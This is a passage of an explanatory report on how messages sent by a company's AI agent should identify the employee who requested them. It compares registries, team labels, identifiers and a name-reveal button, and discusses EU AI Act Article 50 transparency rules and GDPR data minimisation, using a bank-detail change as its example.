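4. Office Agent shows its PPID when it contacts someone at Norwood.
5. Norwood decides how much to check. It can ignore the PPID, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile that the agent allows it to see.
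6. If the message causes harm, Norwood sends the registry a trace request. A neutral third party may hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process.

Norwood probably wouldn't learn Marta's name even from a successful trace. Office Agent's principal is presumably the company, so Norwood would have to ask the company who made the request, and the company might not have recorded it. The design works better for an agent someone runs at home, where the principal and the invoker are usually the same person.

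A trace would also take too long to meet a 5 pm deadline. Hadfield and colleagues write that recipients could trace an agent "as necessary", but the legal process for sensitive data starts only after harm has occurred. Norwood could check the agent's profile much sooner. A profile showing that Office Agent had no authority to change bank details would be more useful than Marta's name.

Hadfield and colleagues believe the system could start with existing standards and no new laws. But checking is optional and a criminal can leave an agent unregistered, so the system would protect Norwood only if its staff refused risky requests from unregistered agents. The registry would also have to track agents that split, merge or copy themselves, some of which might exist for only milliseconds.

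### What each alternative gives Lee and a stranger

Marta's company has simpler options too. Suppose Office Agent writes to Lee and also emails a clerk at Norwood to confirm the new account number. The clerk has never heard of Office Agent and wants to know whether the email is genuine.

| What the message shows | What Lee gets | What Norwood's clerk gets |
|---|---|---|
| No name, but Marta's is in the audit log | Marta's name, if an administrator finds it before 5 pm | Nothing |
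| A team or role, such as "Requested by Sales" | A sign that the request didn't come from procurement, and a team to call | Very little, unless the company's name appears too |
| The organisation's name | Nothing new | A company to call, on a number Norwood already has |
| A traceable identifier | A reference to quote to the service desk | A way to check that the agent is registered, and perhaps what it may do |
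| A name on request | Marta's name, within seconds or days | Marta's name, if the company agrees to give it |

Showing Lee only a team name keeps much of the benefit of showing Marta's name. In the invented example of 1,000 bank-change requests, the risk depended only on whether the requester worked in procurement, so Lee could judge it as well from "Requested by Sales" as from "Requested by Marta, Sales".

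A team name makes it harder to reach someone who knows about the task, because Lee might have to call several people before finding Marta. It also lets a dishonest employee hide among colleagues, who may all come under suspicion. If Marta is the only person in her team, the team's name identifies her anyway.

An identifier gives Lee no such context, but it could still deter some misuse, because reliable tracing can make misuse not worth the risk even if recipients never see a name. But employees would have to know that the company actually traces messages, because the hospital trial suggests that records alone do little to deter people.

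A company could reveal names on request through a button marked "Who asked for this?" If any colleague could press it and see the name at once, Lee would get almost all the benefit of a visible label, but Amir wouldn't be protected, because the site manager would press it too. If someone had to approve each request, Amir would be safer, but Lee might miss the deadline. The company could reveal names instantly for ordinary messages and require approval for complaints and investigations.

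Like the audit log, the button also depends on Lee being suspicious enough to use it. Adding the team name, as in "Requested by Sales", would give Lee a reason to press the button, and only people who asked for Marta's name would see it.

A button would be riskier in the email to Norwood. A fraudster who received or intercepted the email could press it to learn which employee to impersonate. The clerk should call the company instead, and the person who answers can decide whether to pass on Marta's name.

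### What the law requires recipients to know

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds an agent for its own use and runs it under its own name is a provider. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people use their system's output in the EU.

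According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a law that took effect on 27 July gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Article 50's only grace period was for adding machine-readable marks to the output of older systems, and it ended on 2 December.

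Article 50(1) requires disclosure of the AI. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) goes further and calls for agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting".

The European Commission wrote in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), a note dated 20 July, that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. They are still not binding, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret them authoritatively.

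It isn't clear whether "the person" means Marta or her employer, because she triggered the message as part of her job. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission treats a company as the user of an AI system and doesn't count its employees as separate users. By that logic, "AI agent acting for [company name]" would be enough without naming Marta. But the Commission also wants people to know how authority was passed to the agent, which somewhat supports naming her as well.

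The law may not entitle Lee to any notice. The Commission's examples of AI systems obvious enough to be exempt include an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. But the Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly, and it might not cover a clerk who receives a message from an agent they have never used.

Norwood's clerk has a stronger claim to a notice. The Commission suggests an AI label at the top of an agent's email and considers vague terms such as "assistant" insufficient. "Office Agent" may be just as vague, since many human workers are also called agents. An agent-written email under Marta's name alone would probably break the rule too, unless she had properly reviewed it and sent it herself. The Commission also suggests that agents could prove their identity and authority with credentials from EU digital wallets. These credentials could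 serve some of the same purposes as Hadfield and colleagues' registry.

Data-protection law limits how widely a company can show Marta's name, which is personal data even in a work message. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use only the personal data they need for a particular purpose, a principle called data minimisation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of agents must comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act, and gives the example of accounting agents, which handle data about employees and suppliers.

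Data minimisation doesn't rule out invoker attribution, but the company should be able to justify showing the name to each audience. The case for showing Lee the name is strong, because Lee has to decide about a bank change by 5 pm and Marta can explain the request. The case is much weaker for a routine reminder in a channel with 400 members, where "Requested by Sales" would probably be enough. Norwood's clerk mainly needs the company's name and a way to contact it.

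The company's purpose in showing names also limits how it can use them later. If it shows names so that recipients can check messages, it would need a separate justification for using them to count how often each employee relies on AI.
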